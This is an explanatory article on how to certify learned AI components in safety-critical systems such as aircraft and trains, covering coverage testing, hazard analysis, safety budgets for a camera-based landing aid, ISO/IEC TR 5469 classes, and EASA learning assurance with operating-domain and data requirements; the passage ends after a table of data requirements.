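# Certifying safety-critical AI: what to borrow from conventional safety engineering, which AI techniques already help, and what research is missing

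## What certification asks for, and why learned components do not fit it

A safety-critical system is an engineered system whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment, such as an aircraft, car, train, pacemaker or nuclear reactor. Before such a system enters service, an authority or an independent assessor usually has to certify it, which means formally accepting that it meets its safety requirements. Assurance is the planned work and evidence that justify confidence that it meets them. Engineers developed their assurance methods for physical parts and for software that people write line by line. Many newer systems also contain a learned component, which is a part whose behaviour developers fitted to data, together with the data processing around it. The old methods still apply to learned components, but much of the evidence they produce does not support the same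 conclusions as it does for conventional parts.

### From a hazard to tested code

In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as train doors opening while the train moves, and risk combines how often the harm happens with how bad it is. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines a system as safe when its risk is below the tolerable risk, which is the level society accepts in a given context. That level can be very low, and it differs between a commercial flight and a military mission in the same aircraft. The report cites a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights for commercial jets in 2022. At that rate, someone who flew every day would wait about 25,000 years, on average, for a fatal accident.

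An assurance level sets how much rigour a component needs, based on the harm its failure could cause. General industry uses safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. Aviation uses design assurance levels (DAL) A to E, with A the strictest.

Engineers designing the train doors start with a hazard analysis, which shows that passengers could fall from a moving train or step out where there is no platform. They write a system requirement that the doors stay locked unless the train is standing still beside a platform. They refine this into a software requirement that the doors unlock only if the measured speed is zero and a trackside beacon reports a platform on that side. A programmer implements it as `if speed == 0 and beacon: unlock()`. Testers then check the routine against the software requirement, the whole door controller against its design, and finally the train against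 the system requirement. Engineers call this process the V-model because they draw it as a V, with specification and design descending on the left and tests rising on the right, each test opposite the document it checks against.

Traceability links the stages of the V. Developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to a test that checks it, and trace every piece of code back to a requirement that justifies it. Tracing backward matters as much as tracing forward, because code without a requirement may do something nobody asked for.

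Most of the conventional standards follow this pattern. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. Under it, a developer analyses the hazards, assigns a SIL to each safety function and applies stricter methods as the level rises. ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles, with its own scale from ASIL A to ASIL D. DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software (ED-12C in Europe), comes from a separate line whose first version dates from 1982 (Holloway and Graydon, *Explicate '78*, 2018), some sixteen years before IEC 61508. DO-178C contains 71 objectives, 43 of them about verification, according to Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*.

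DO-178C relies on an argument that its text never states, which Holloway reconstructed for NASA in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*. A separate safety process gives the software team requirements that are supposed to include everything needed for safety. If they do, software that satisfies them is safe, and the team only has to show that the software is correct. Holloway notes that correctness does not imply safety in general; it does here because the requirements already cover safety. For learned components, the assumption that the requirements are complete is the hardest part of the argument to justify.

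### What structural coverage is for

Testers derive their tests from the requirements, which leaves open whether the tests were thorough. Structural coverage analysis answers this by recording which parts of the code the tests actually executed. Holloway insists that it is a measurement of the tests and no form of testing itself. How much coverage a team must reach depends on the level:

| DO-178C level | Worst effect of a software failure | Structural coverage required |
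|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) |
| B | Hazardous | Every decision takes every outcome |
| C | Major | Every statement runs |
| D | Minor | None |
| E | No safety effect | None |

MC/DC requires decision coverage, plus tests showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Three tests are enough for the door code: stationary with a beacon (unlocks), moving with a beacon (stays locked), and stationary without a beacon (stays locked). Comparing the first test with each of the others isolates one condition. For a decision with ten conditions, eleven tests can be enough, while testing every combination would take 1,024. The test-tool vendor LDRA notes that IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 also recommend MC/DC at their highest integrity levels.

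The measurement also reveals code that does not trace to any requirement. Suppose a programmer left in a maintenance shortcut, `if service_key: unlock()`. No requirement covers a service key, so no test sets one, the call to `unlock()` never runs, and the coverage report shows a gap that someone has to account for. This works because special cases in hand-written software appear as visible branches.

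### Learning from data, and a network with two neurons

In supervised learning, developers give a training algorithm many examples labelled with the right answer, such as an image labelled "pedestrian". The algorithm adjusts the numbers in a model until the model's answers are close to the labels, and developers hope the model will also answer well on inputs it never saw. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in a real or simulated environment and receives rewards or penalties instead of labelled answers. By trial and error, it learns a policy, which is a rule that maps each observed state to an action.

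The model is often a neural network. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. The most common function is the ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are inputs to the next. In a large network, training determines the values of millions or billions of weights.

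Two neurons are enough to show what happens to coverage. Suppose a network must report how far a train has stopped from its mark, so that the doors open only when the error is small. The input *x* is the train's position along a ten-metre stretch, with the mark at 5. The right answer is the distance |*x* − 5|, and this network computes it exactly:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x* − 5), *h*₂ = max(0, 5 − *x*), output = *h*₁ + *h*₂

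The program that runs the network loops over the neurons, computes each sum and checks whether it is positive. A single test at *x* = 7 makes the first sum 2 and the second −2, so it runs every statement and takes the only decision both ways. Because that decision has just one condition, the test meets even the MC/DC criterion of Level A. A second test at *x* = 3 activates the other neuron, so the two tests together also cover every neuron. Both return the correct output, 2.

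Now change only the last set of numbers, so that the output is 4 − *h*₁ − *h*₂.

| Position *x* (m) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required output | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| First network | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Second network | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The second network runs on the same code, passes the same two tests and also reaches full coverage. But it outputs an error of zero when the train has stopped four metres off its mark, and an error of four metres when the train has stopped exactly on it.

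Full-size networks have the same problem. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a paper from two helicopter makers and an avionics company, notes that one test case can bring a real network to 100% coverage. *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, from NASA, calls the neuron-counting variant easy to satisfy and not very meaningful. Testing every pattern of neurons switched on and off would be more informative, because a ReLU network is a linear function within each pattern. But a network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, roughly a 1 followed by 90 zeros, which is too many to test.

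### Where the conventional argument breaks

Coverage is the easiest failure to demonstrate, but it is probably not the deepest. Suppose the railway replaces its trackside beacons with a camera and a network that recognises platforms. The software requirement used to say "the beacon reports a platform". What does it say now? Nobody knows how to define a platform in terms of pixel values, which is why the developers turned to machine learning in the first place. They have a large set of labelled pictures, and the pictures stand in for the specification. Goodloe calls a specification actionable when it is precise enough to test or prove something against it, and he regards the lack of one as the central obstacle. Without it, a tester who feeds in a new picture has no independent rule for deciding whether the answer is right, apart from asking a person to look. There is a logical trap here as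 well. If the data set is the specification, then no one can call the data set wrong, even if it contains no platform under snow. Some requirement has to exist outside the data for anyone to judge the data by. (In reinforcement learning the reward has the same awkward position: it scores behaviour without saying what the behaviour should be.)

Learned components are hard to certify when they handle perception, but easier when they replace a calculation that engineers already understand, because the engineers can keep the old specification. Goodloe gives the example of aircraft fuel management, where a network might do a known job with less computing.

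Learned components also weaken traceability. An assessor can trace the requirement for platform detection to the network as a whole, and the developers can record which data and which training run produced it, but the requirement can't be traced to individual weights. An assessor can find in the requirements why the door code contains `speed == 0`, but the only explanation for why one weight among ten million is 0.0137 is that training produced that value. The code that multiplies and adds can be traced to its own requirements, but it is the same for every network, good or bad, as the two-neuron example showed. A reviewer therefore can't remove an unwanted function by finding and deleting a line of code.

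A network can also give very different outputs for nearby inputs. The National Academies reproduce a well-known example in which a change invisible to the eye makes an image classifier label a school bus an ostrich. This happens largely because images have so many pixels that tiny changes to each can add up to a large effect. For example, a score might add up 100,000 pixel values, each with a weight of about 0.01 in size. If every pixel shifts by 0.005, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by about 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 5. No viewer would notice the shift, but it may well be enough to change the label. A network *N* is called locally robust at an input *x*₀, within a distance δ, if no such change of label occurs, meaning that *N*(*x*) = *N*(*x*₀) for every *x* with ‖*x* − *x*₀‖ ≤ δ. Local robustness is one of the few actionable specifications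 for perception networks, which Goodloe suggests is partly why it attracts so much research.

Ordinary software can also change its output abruptly. A train's doors, for example, unlock at zero speed and stay locked just above it. But that change is written in the source code, a requirement explains it, and testers use coverage analysis to check that they have tested both sides of it. A trained network has no such list of places where its answer changes, so a correct answer on one picture is little evidence that it will be correct on similar pictures. Whether carefully designed noise would reach a train's camera is a separate question, and mostly one of security.

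Finally, training optimises an average. The algorithm reduces total error over the training examples, and developers report accuracy on a held-back set that resembles them. A safety requirement usually covers every case in the operating domain, the stated conditions in which the system may work. If people in wheelchairs made up 0.5% of the test examples, a pedestrian detector that missed all of them and found everyone else would still score 99.5%. Typical error rates are also far higher than those safety engineers work with. An error rate of 5% is excellent on the ImageNet picture benchmark, but some critical subsystems must fail less than once in a billion. The measured average also holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test data. Statistical theory bounds the error on new inputs, but the National Academies point out that practice violates the assumptions behind those bounds,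 and that current models are poor at detecting inputs outside what their training covered.

One conventional standard, ISO 21448, addresses part of this. It deals with the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, which covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but meets a situation beyond its abilities. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed the standard's preliminary version. They agreed with its framing but found no strict criteria for unfamiliar inputs, adversarial examples or uncertainty.

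### The aviation industry's own account

The aviation industry reached a similar diagnosis. In 2019 the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint group on AI, which grew to more than 500 engineers and researchers, including regulators (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, *EUROCAE WG114*, 2021). Its first product was a statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), numbered AIR6988 by SAE and ER-022 by EUROCAE. The group examined whether the existing standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware suit typical machine learning development. EUROCAE's *ER-022* (2021) announcement describes the result as a gap analysis of how and why those standards "cannot be reliably used".

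Several of the concerns that Bezzecchi and colleagues list match the breaks above: specifications that consist of data, training data that may be insufficient, and unintended behaviour that ordinary verification misses. The group added that designers and users may be unable to interpret what a model does, and that a component with probabilistic performance has to work beside conventional parts whose designers expect deterministic behaviour. A later presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), is named after the standard that the group went on to draft. It reduces the gap to a contrast between engineering from knowledge and engineering from data.

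A committee set up to write a new standard was always likely to find that the industry needed one. But many of its members build aircraft and avionics, and a finding that DO-178C already sufficed would have saved them years of work. The group concluded only that the old methods are insufficient *on their own*, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who themselves stress that a trained network's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable.

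Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, used a compact neural network to replace a heavy computation in a cockpit function that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, agreed with Collins on how to show compliance for the function. Collins deliberately chose a low-criticality function, at Level D. DO-178C requires no structural coverage at that level, so the agreement did not address the coverage problem.

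For anything more critical, the missing evidence has to come from somewhere else. Gabreau and colleagues had already named candidates in their February 2021 keynote. Some are conventional safety engineering methods, such as limiting a component's output, having dissimilar components vote, using independent monitors and writing structured safety arguments. Others come from AI research, where some techniques already deliver a property that a certifier wants. These include mathematical checks of a trained model's robustness and training methods that guarantee it. The National Academies found minimal interaction between the safety engineering and machine learning communities, so each may have many useful methods that the other has not yet adopted.

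## Setting the safety target and the learned component's share of it

Engineers set a safety target for a whole system in its surroundings, then derive each component's target from it. The FAA certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the FAA accepts software as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft, because the hazards lie in the world around the software.

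The safety target is partly a political choice. Bloomfield and Rushby note that societies tolerate deaths on the road more readily than deaths in aviation or rail. By one judgement they report, a death caused by an autonomous vehicle is a hundred times less tolerable than one caused by a human driver. In civil aviation, the usual limit for a catastrophic failure is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which regulators reached by rough arithmetic. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one serious accident from system failures in ten million hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, and divided the allowance equally among them. The 10⁻⁹ limit therefore covers only one of those failures,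 and a learned component that could contribute to it gets only part of that limit.

An imaginary landing aid illustrates how the safety target is divided. A camera in the nose films the runway, and a neural network estimates from each picture how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path. The autopilot follows the estimate, a separate monitor checks it, and the crew watch both.

### Hazard analysis with one learned part

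In a functional hazard assessment, engineers list what the system is supposed to do, work out how each function could go wrong, and grade the effects. If the landing aid's guidance disappears and the crew know it, they climb away and try again, which is a minor event. If the guidance is wrong in fog, close to the ground, and nobody notices, the result is catastrophic. This assessment works just as well for a learned component, because it doesn't depend on how the function is built. Wrong answers are far more dangerous than missing ones, so designers can turn some catastrophic failures into minor ones by making the aid withhold doubtful estimates. But the assessment doesn't show how often wrong answers will occur, or on which pictures.

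A fault tree starts from the catastrophic event and works down to its causes. Engineers join causes with an AND gate if all of them must occur, and multiply their probabilities if they are independent. They use an OR gate if any one cause is enough, and add the probabilities if the events are rare. The landing aid flies the aircraft into the ground if the estimate is wrong AND the monitor misses the error AND the crew or a back-up fails to step in. Below "the estimate is wrong" is an OR gate with at least three branches: a camera fault, a processor fault, and a working network misreading an uncorrupted picture. Engineers can look up failure rates for cameras and processors, but not for the misreading, because its rate depends on which pictures the network receives in flight.

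Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. Engineers take each part in turn, list the ways it can fail and trace the effects of each failure up through the system. The method is good at exposing single faults that nothing else would catch, and civil aviation doesn't allow any single fault to cause a catastrophe. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Boeing 737 MCAS crashes as an egregious breach of this rule, because the developers had not dealt with the failure of one angle-of-attack sensor. They add that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, and that the problem lay in requirements that left a hazard uncovered.

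For the landing aid, FMEA works well for faults such as a frozen picture or a flipped bit in the processor's memory. It does not work for individual weights, because a single weight has no function of its own and so no list of ways to fail. Analysts can instead treat the whole network as one part and list its possible wrong outputs: it finds no runway, picks a taxiway, reports a steady offset or lags by half a second. They can also analyse the process that produced the network. For example, if the people labelling the pictures always marked the wrong corner of the runway, every estimate would be off by the same amount.

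STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed, treats safety as a control problem. Analysts diagram who commands what and what feedback each controller gets. They then check each command for four errors: giving it when it is unsafe, failing to give it when it is needed, giving it at the wrong moment, and stopping it too soon or too late. One unsafe command here is "keep descending" when the aircraft has lined up with a taxiway.

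The crew's behaviour is one reason that might happen. In the fault tree, the crew's vigilance matters only when the monitor has missed the error, so no warning has sounded. Pilots who have flown for years with a silent monitor have good reason to relax. If a simulator study found that crews miss 1 error in 100, but its pilots were expecting faults, the real rate is probably higher. STPA is good at finding interactions like this, in which every part behaves as designed, but it doesn't produce probabilities. As with the other three methods, an analyst can write down "the network takes the taxiway for the runway" but can't tell from the weights when that will happen.

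### Hazards with nothing broken

ISO 21448 addresses hazards in road vehicles that arise even though nothing has broken. A network misreading a sunlit wet runway is the same kind of hazard. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver relying on a motorway assistant in a city, and the National Academies describe it as a complement to the failure-based standards.

The standard distinguishes a functional insufficiency, a weakness in the specification or performance, from a triggering condition, the situation that turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour. Developers search for triggering conditions, estimate the risk from each, and then improve the function or restrict its use. They also sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, aiming to reduce the known hazardous scenarios and to find and reduce the unknown ones.

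The same approach suits the landing aid, although ISO 21448 doesn't apply to aircraft. Candidate conditions include snow over the markings, a parallel taxiway as wide as the runway, and low sun on wet tarmac. The chance of a wrong approach is then a sum over conditions:

P(wrong) = Σ P(condition) × P(wrong | condition)

Suppose low sun on a wet runway occurs in 1 approach in 200, and the network gets 1 in 50 of those wrong. This condition alone contributes 1/200 × 1/50, or 1 wrong approach in 10,000. An airline that lands every evening at a rainy airport with a west-facing runway might meet the condition in 1 approach in 10, which would raise the contribution to 1 in 500 with no change to the network. A single accuracy figure hides this difference because it is an average over one particular mix of conditions.

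The sum covers only conditions that somebody has thought of. Nuclear engineers face a similarly endless range of possible accidents, which they bound with justified worst cases, such as the largest credible tsunami. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that this will be easy for AI, where events vary along many dimensions and an adequate set of worst cases may be hard to list. For example, the set of pictures that look like a runway to a particular network, unlike bad weather at an airport, has no obvious worst case.

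### The landing aid's budget

Suppose the target for undetected wrong guidance is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour and the aircraft makes one approach per hour. The monitor misses 1 wrong output in 1,000, and the crew or back-up fails 1 time in 100. If *p* is the chance that the component is wrong during an approach, and the three failures are independent, then

*p* × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁹, so *p* = 10⁻⁴

The component is allowed to be wrong in 1 approach in 10,000. At an airport where 500 aircraft with the aid land each day, that would be one wrong approach every 20 days, and nearly all of these would be caught.

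The result depends on the assumptions. On half-hour flights there are two approaches per flight hour, so the allowance tightens to 1 in 20,000. On ten-hour flights it loosens to 1 in 1,000, although a longer flight does not make the landing any safer for the passengers. If the camera and the processor need half of the allowance for their own faults, the network's share halves. The most fragile assumption is that the network and the monitor fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers cannot simply assume this, and a fogged lens that misled both would make it invalid to multiply their failure probabilities.

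Machine learning teams usually measure errors per picture, so they need to convert the budget into an error rate per video frame. Suppose the aid processes ten frames a second for the last 100 seconds, or 1,000 frames per approach. If a single wrong frame is dangerous and errors occur independently, the network may get only about 1 frame in 10 million wrong. If each error lasts the whole approach, 1 wrong frame in 10,000 is acceptable, because all the wrong frames fall in the same few approaches.

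A real aid would probably smooth its estimates, and an aircraft can't react to a tenth of a second of bad guidance. So suppose instead that only ten wrong frames in a row, a full second, are dangerous. The table compares the two designs, assuming that a run of errors has the same chance of ending at each frame.

| How the errors cluster | Frames that may be wrong, if any wrong frame is dangerous | Frames that may be wrong, if only ten in a row are dangerous |
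|---|---|---|
| Independent from frame to frame | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 5 |
| Runs of 2 frames on average | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Runs of 10 frames on average | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 390,000 |
| Runs of 100 frames on average | 1 in 110,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Whole approach wrong or right | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The same safety target thus allows anything from 1 wrong frame in 5 to 1 in 10 million. With smoothing, the worst case is a run of errors about as long as the smoothing period, because such runs are long enough to do harm and short enough to be frequent. The 1 in 5 figure assumes that errors are independent. If a team relied on it and its network's errors came in runs of ten, the aircraft would experience several dangerous runs in every approach.

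Video errors are unlikely to be independent. Two frames a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene, and the low sun is still there in the next one. A thousand frames from one approach are therefore much closer to one piece of evidence than to a thousand. The team should state the requirement per approach, test on whole approaches, and record how long errors last as well as how often they occur. (How many approaches that takes is a matter for the section on testing.)

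### What the ImageNet comparison gets wrong

The National Academies illustrate the gap between machine learning and safety engineering with two numbers. They report that the best image classifier reaches 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet, while a common baseline for a safety-critical system is an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or 99.9999999% accuracy. The classifier's error rate is 30 million times the baseline, but that ratio doesn't mean much because both numbers have problems.

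The 97.0% comes from *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019). It is a top-five score, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. The model's first guess was right 84.3% of the time. A landing aid gets one guess, so 15.7% is the fairer error rate. But the model was six years old when the Academies published, and later models have passed 90% on the first guess.

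The Academies' text gives no unit for its 10⁻⁹. *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, by Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, puts the probability of a dangerous failure in the most critical systems at around 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation, or about one failure in 114,000 years, but it too compares this figure with a classifier's 99% accuracy. The first figure measures failures per hour, while the second measures errors per picture. IEC 61508 shows how much the unit matters. SIL 4 means between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour for a function in continuous use, but between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ failures per demand for one that is needed less than once a year.

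For the landing aid, we can convert the error rate into errors per flight hour. At 1,000 frames an hour, a 3% error rate means 30 wrong frames an hour, which widens the gap to 10⁻⁹ to a factor of 30 billion. But a wrong frame doesn't necessarily cause a crash, and after accounting for the protection the monitor and crew provide, the component is allowed to be wrong in 1 approach in 10,000. If errors last for whole approaches, a 3% error rate is 300 times too high, and 15.7% is about 1,600 times too high. Neither percentage predicts how well a network would find a runway, because ImageNet models choose among a thousand categories, many of which are dog breeds.

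The Academies' conclusion still holds that existing machine learning methods cannot close the gap alone, and that designers must add fault detection, other sensors such as radar and lidar, or a component that reliably reports its own uncertainty. The landing aid also needs such help, because without the monitor and the crew, its network would have to meet 10⁻⁹ per approach by itself. But closing a factor-of-300 gap in the component is a very different research problem from closing a factor-of-30-million gap, and a funder who assumes the larger gap may give up on components that a good architecture could use.

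### Sorting AI by how a system uses it and what anyone can show about it

A budget is only useful if someone can produce evidence that the component meets it. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report on when that is possible, written around IEC 61508. India adopted its text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It offers an example scheme that sorts AI in two ways, starting with how the system uses it:

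| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, which can act on it automatically |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but with no automatic decisions (for example, diagnostics) |
| B1 | A development tool only, for a function that can decide automatically |
| B2 | A development tool only, with no automatic decisions |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
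| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it cannot affect it |

The other axis is the technology class. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Those standards are only partly sufficient for Class II, but developers can identify additional methods to show that the technology has the required properties. No known methods suffice for Class III. At Level D, the existing standards are enough for any class because they cover the separation. The report allows learning during operation only at Level D, so systems at Levels A1 to C must stop learning before they enter service.

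Parts of one component can fall into different classes. The C++ libraries that run a network can be Class I, while the trained model is more likely Class II or III. The two-neuron example in the previous section shows why, since its code was ordinary and reviewable but its parameters were dangerous.

For the landing aid, the scheme is only an illustration, because aviation doesn't use IEC 61508 as its reference. The autopilot follows the network's estimate, which makes it Level A1. The class is harder to settle, because the report's test for Class II is whether additional methods can achieve the necessary risk reduction, and how much is necessary depends on the budget. A network that may be wrong in 1 approach in 10,000, in a narrow operating domain, could arguably be Class II. With no monitor and no back-up, the same network would have to reach 10⁻⁹ alone and would fall into Class III.

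A turbine's protection system might use a fitted curve to estimate bearing wear from vibration and temperature, and show the result to maintenance staff. This use is Level A2, and Class I is plausible if the physics of the wear is well understood, because the model can then be transparent and reasonably complete. The Bureau of Indian Standards text treats such models as compatible with ordinary safety requirements. It also says the evaluation can change with the importance of the diagnosis, so the classification would need to be reassessed if the turbine depended on the estimate to shut down in time.

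The third system is a learned optimiser that adjusts temperatures in a chemical plant, where a conventional trip system shuts the reactor down if it overheats. The optimiser has no safety function, but it may run the reactor closer to the limit for a better yield. Suppose the trip system fails 1 time in 1,000. If the optimiser makes the reactor overheat once a year instead of once in ten years, accidents go from 1 in 10,000 years to 1 in 1,000 years. This puts the optimiser at Level C, for which the report gives a changed demand on a safety system as its example. If hard-wired limits on the settings kept the optimiser from affecting how often the reactor overheats, it would move to Level D, and its class would no longer matter.

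The scheme is more useful for deciding what to change in a design than for deciding whether a given network belongs in Class II. For Class II it calls for an "appropriate set of requirements", which the developer has to assemble from the report's later clauses, including one on applying FMEA to the training process.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, should be firmer. Part 1 sets requirements for processes, methods and architectures, for use alongside existing safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* entry. Part 2 gives guidance on the same subjects, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, and Part 3 gives examples. The series was still in draft at the last recorded stage, when the comment period on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026. For now, developers can follow TR 5469 but cannot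 claim compliance with it as they could with a standard.

The third edition of IEC 61508 is closer to publication. The committee registered the final draft of the software part on 1 June 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page lists the new edition as expected in early 2027. IEC lists a separate annex of guidance on data-driven systems among the changes to the software part. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 3* also adopts the three technology classes and refers readers to TR 5469 and TS 22440 for details. It says the software part applies to Class I but does not make clear whether that part also covers Classes II and III, where most neural networks belong.

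## Specifying the learned component: operating domain, data and development process

Nobody can define a runway in terms of pixels, so the landing aid's team can't turn the network's safety budget into requirements precise enough to program from. Regulators and standards bodies have responded by shifting much of the specification to the conditions in which the network must work and what the data must contain. They also expect the team to keep evidence of every step from the data to the finished component.

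The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this learning assurance. In the definition that Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, it covers all the planned actions that justify adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The component must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise (work about as well on new inputs from the operating domain as on its development data), and be robust against noise and adverse conditions.

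### The W-shaped life cycle

EASA worked out the process with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops neural networks for aircraft. Their report *CoDANN II* turns the conventional V diagram into a W, which still starts with system requirements and ends with system verification. On the first descent, developers write requirements for the learned component, prepare the data, plan the training and train the model. On the climb to the middle peak, they verify the trained model in the laboratory. On the second descent, they turn it into software or hardware for the aircraft. On the last climb, they verify the installed model, check the data and the learning independently, and verify the component against its requirements.

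The second descent exists because the model that developers train is rarely the one that runs on the aircraft. They train it on large computers, using tools unsuitable for an aircraft, and then convert it to run on a small avionics processor.

### Drawing the boundary of the operating domain

The team needs to define the operating domain first, because every later step refers to it. EASA asks for one domain for the whole system and a more detailed one for the learned component. Aviation documents call the second the operational design domain (ODD). For example, the landing aid's system domain might allow rain of up to 4 mm an hour. The team can't infer much from that limit about the images that reach the network, so the component's domain needs entries for drops on the lens, glare and image brightness. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026)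 identifies this step as a weak point, reporting that EASA's framework offers only limited guidance on how to derive the component's domain from the system's and keep the two traceable.

A simple operating domain can be a list of limits. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that finds defects in pictures of welds. Experts specified the acceptable brightness and allowed the part to be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and shifted by up to 5 mm.

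The landing aid needs limits on how distance and height combine, as well as on each separately. Suppose the team allows distances from 0.3 to 5 km from the runway and heights from 15 to 300 m. Each range is sensible, but together they allow an aircraft 300 m up and 300 m away, looking down at the runway at 45 degrees. A normal approach descends at about 3 degrees, so the team also requires the angle down to the runway to be between 2.5 and 3.5 degrees. At 2 km, this leaves heights from 87 to 122 m. The rule removes about five-sixths of the original combinations, so the team doesn't have to collect pictures for them.

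Experts can write that rule because the geometry is simple, but they have more trouble with relations that depend on the weather, such as how visibility, sun angle and a wet surface combine.

### Deriving the domain from recorded data

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, tried to recover such relations from recorded operation. Their method starts with points that engineers accept as inside the domain, each a list of numbers such as speed and height. Every recorded point *aᵢ* gets a bell-shaped score, which is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance:

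αᵢ(*x*) = exp(−½ Σₖ (*xₖ* − *aᵢₖ*)² / *wᵢₖ*²)

Here *k* runs over the parameters and *wᵢₖ* is the width of the bell for each one. A new condition *x* then gets a combined score from all the recorded points:

α(*x*) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(*x*))

The condition counts as inside if α(*x*) reaches a threshold. For example, if two nearby points give scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest give scores near zero, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, the condition is inside, although neither point would reach it alone.

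The width of each bell depends on the spacing of the data. Where points are dense, the bells are wide enough to cover the gaps between neighbours, while an isolated point gets a narrow bell that raises the score only close to that point. If engineers also have examples of conditions outside the domain, the algorithm finds the one with the highest score, narrows the bell that contributes most to it, and repeats until every outside example scores below a set limit. Finally, the team uses inside points that it held back to pick a threshold, so that no more than a chosen share of future points like them, say 10%, would be classified as outside.

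Christensen and colleagues tested this on collision avoidance between aircraft, where they knew the true domain. For the part that advises climbing or descending, they used 622,110 recorded states. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside the domain. But at the 10% threshold, it recognised only 59% of the test conditions inside the domain, and only 46% for the part that advises turning. These figures are consistent with the 10% limit, because the limit applies to conditions like the recorded ones, and many of the test conditions came from parts of the domain that the recordings didn't cover.

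The obvious alternative is to stretch a convex boundary around all the data, like a rubber band around pins. In an experiment with a forbidden region inside the domain, that boundary wrongly accepted 55% of the forbidden conditions. The new method accepted 4%, or 0.6% once it had examples from the region. The method was less reliable with more parameters and few data points. In one sparse five-parameter test at a fixed threshold, its region overlapped the true one by at most 3% with the default bell widths and by up to 59% with narrower bells.

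Christensen and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit, that conditions common in the data are not necessarily safe. If pilots often continue approaches in fog that they should have abandoned, the domain will include those approaches, and it will exclude a safe runway that nobody recorded. The method is therefore more useful for checking a domain defined by experts than for replacing it. Each disagreement between the two gives the team a specific question to investigate, such as why the recordings contain no approaches in snow. The data still have to cover whatever domain the team settles on, and *Verifiable ODD Coverage in AI-Based Systems* (2026) presents a method for showing that they do, also tried on collision avoidance.

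### A data requirement that a data set can fail

EASA's guidance requires developers to define what they need from the data, including completeness, accuracy and correct labels, and then to verify the data against it. A useful data requirement is one that a data set could fail. Here are two versions for the low sun and wet runway that caused trouble in the hazard analysis:

| Part of the requirement | Badly written | Well written |
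|---|---|---|
| Condition | Difficult light | Wet runway, with the sun less than 10° above the horizon and within 30° of the approach direction |
| Amount | A sufficient number of pictures | At least 300 whole approaches in the test set |
| Variety | Representative airports | At least 30 runways and 100 dates, with no runway supplying more than 5% of the approaches |
| Labels | Accurate | Runway corners within 2 pixels of their surveyed positions, confirmed on 500 random frames by someone who did not label them |
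| Separation | Independent of the training data | No runway in the test set appears in any other set |

Nearly any collection of pictures could satisfy the left-hand version, because the supplier decides what "sufficient" and "representative" mean. An assessor can check the right-hand version by counting.

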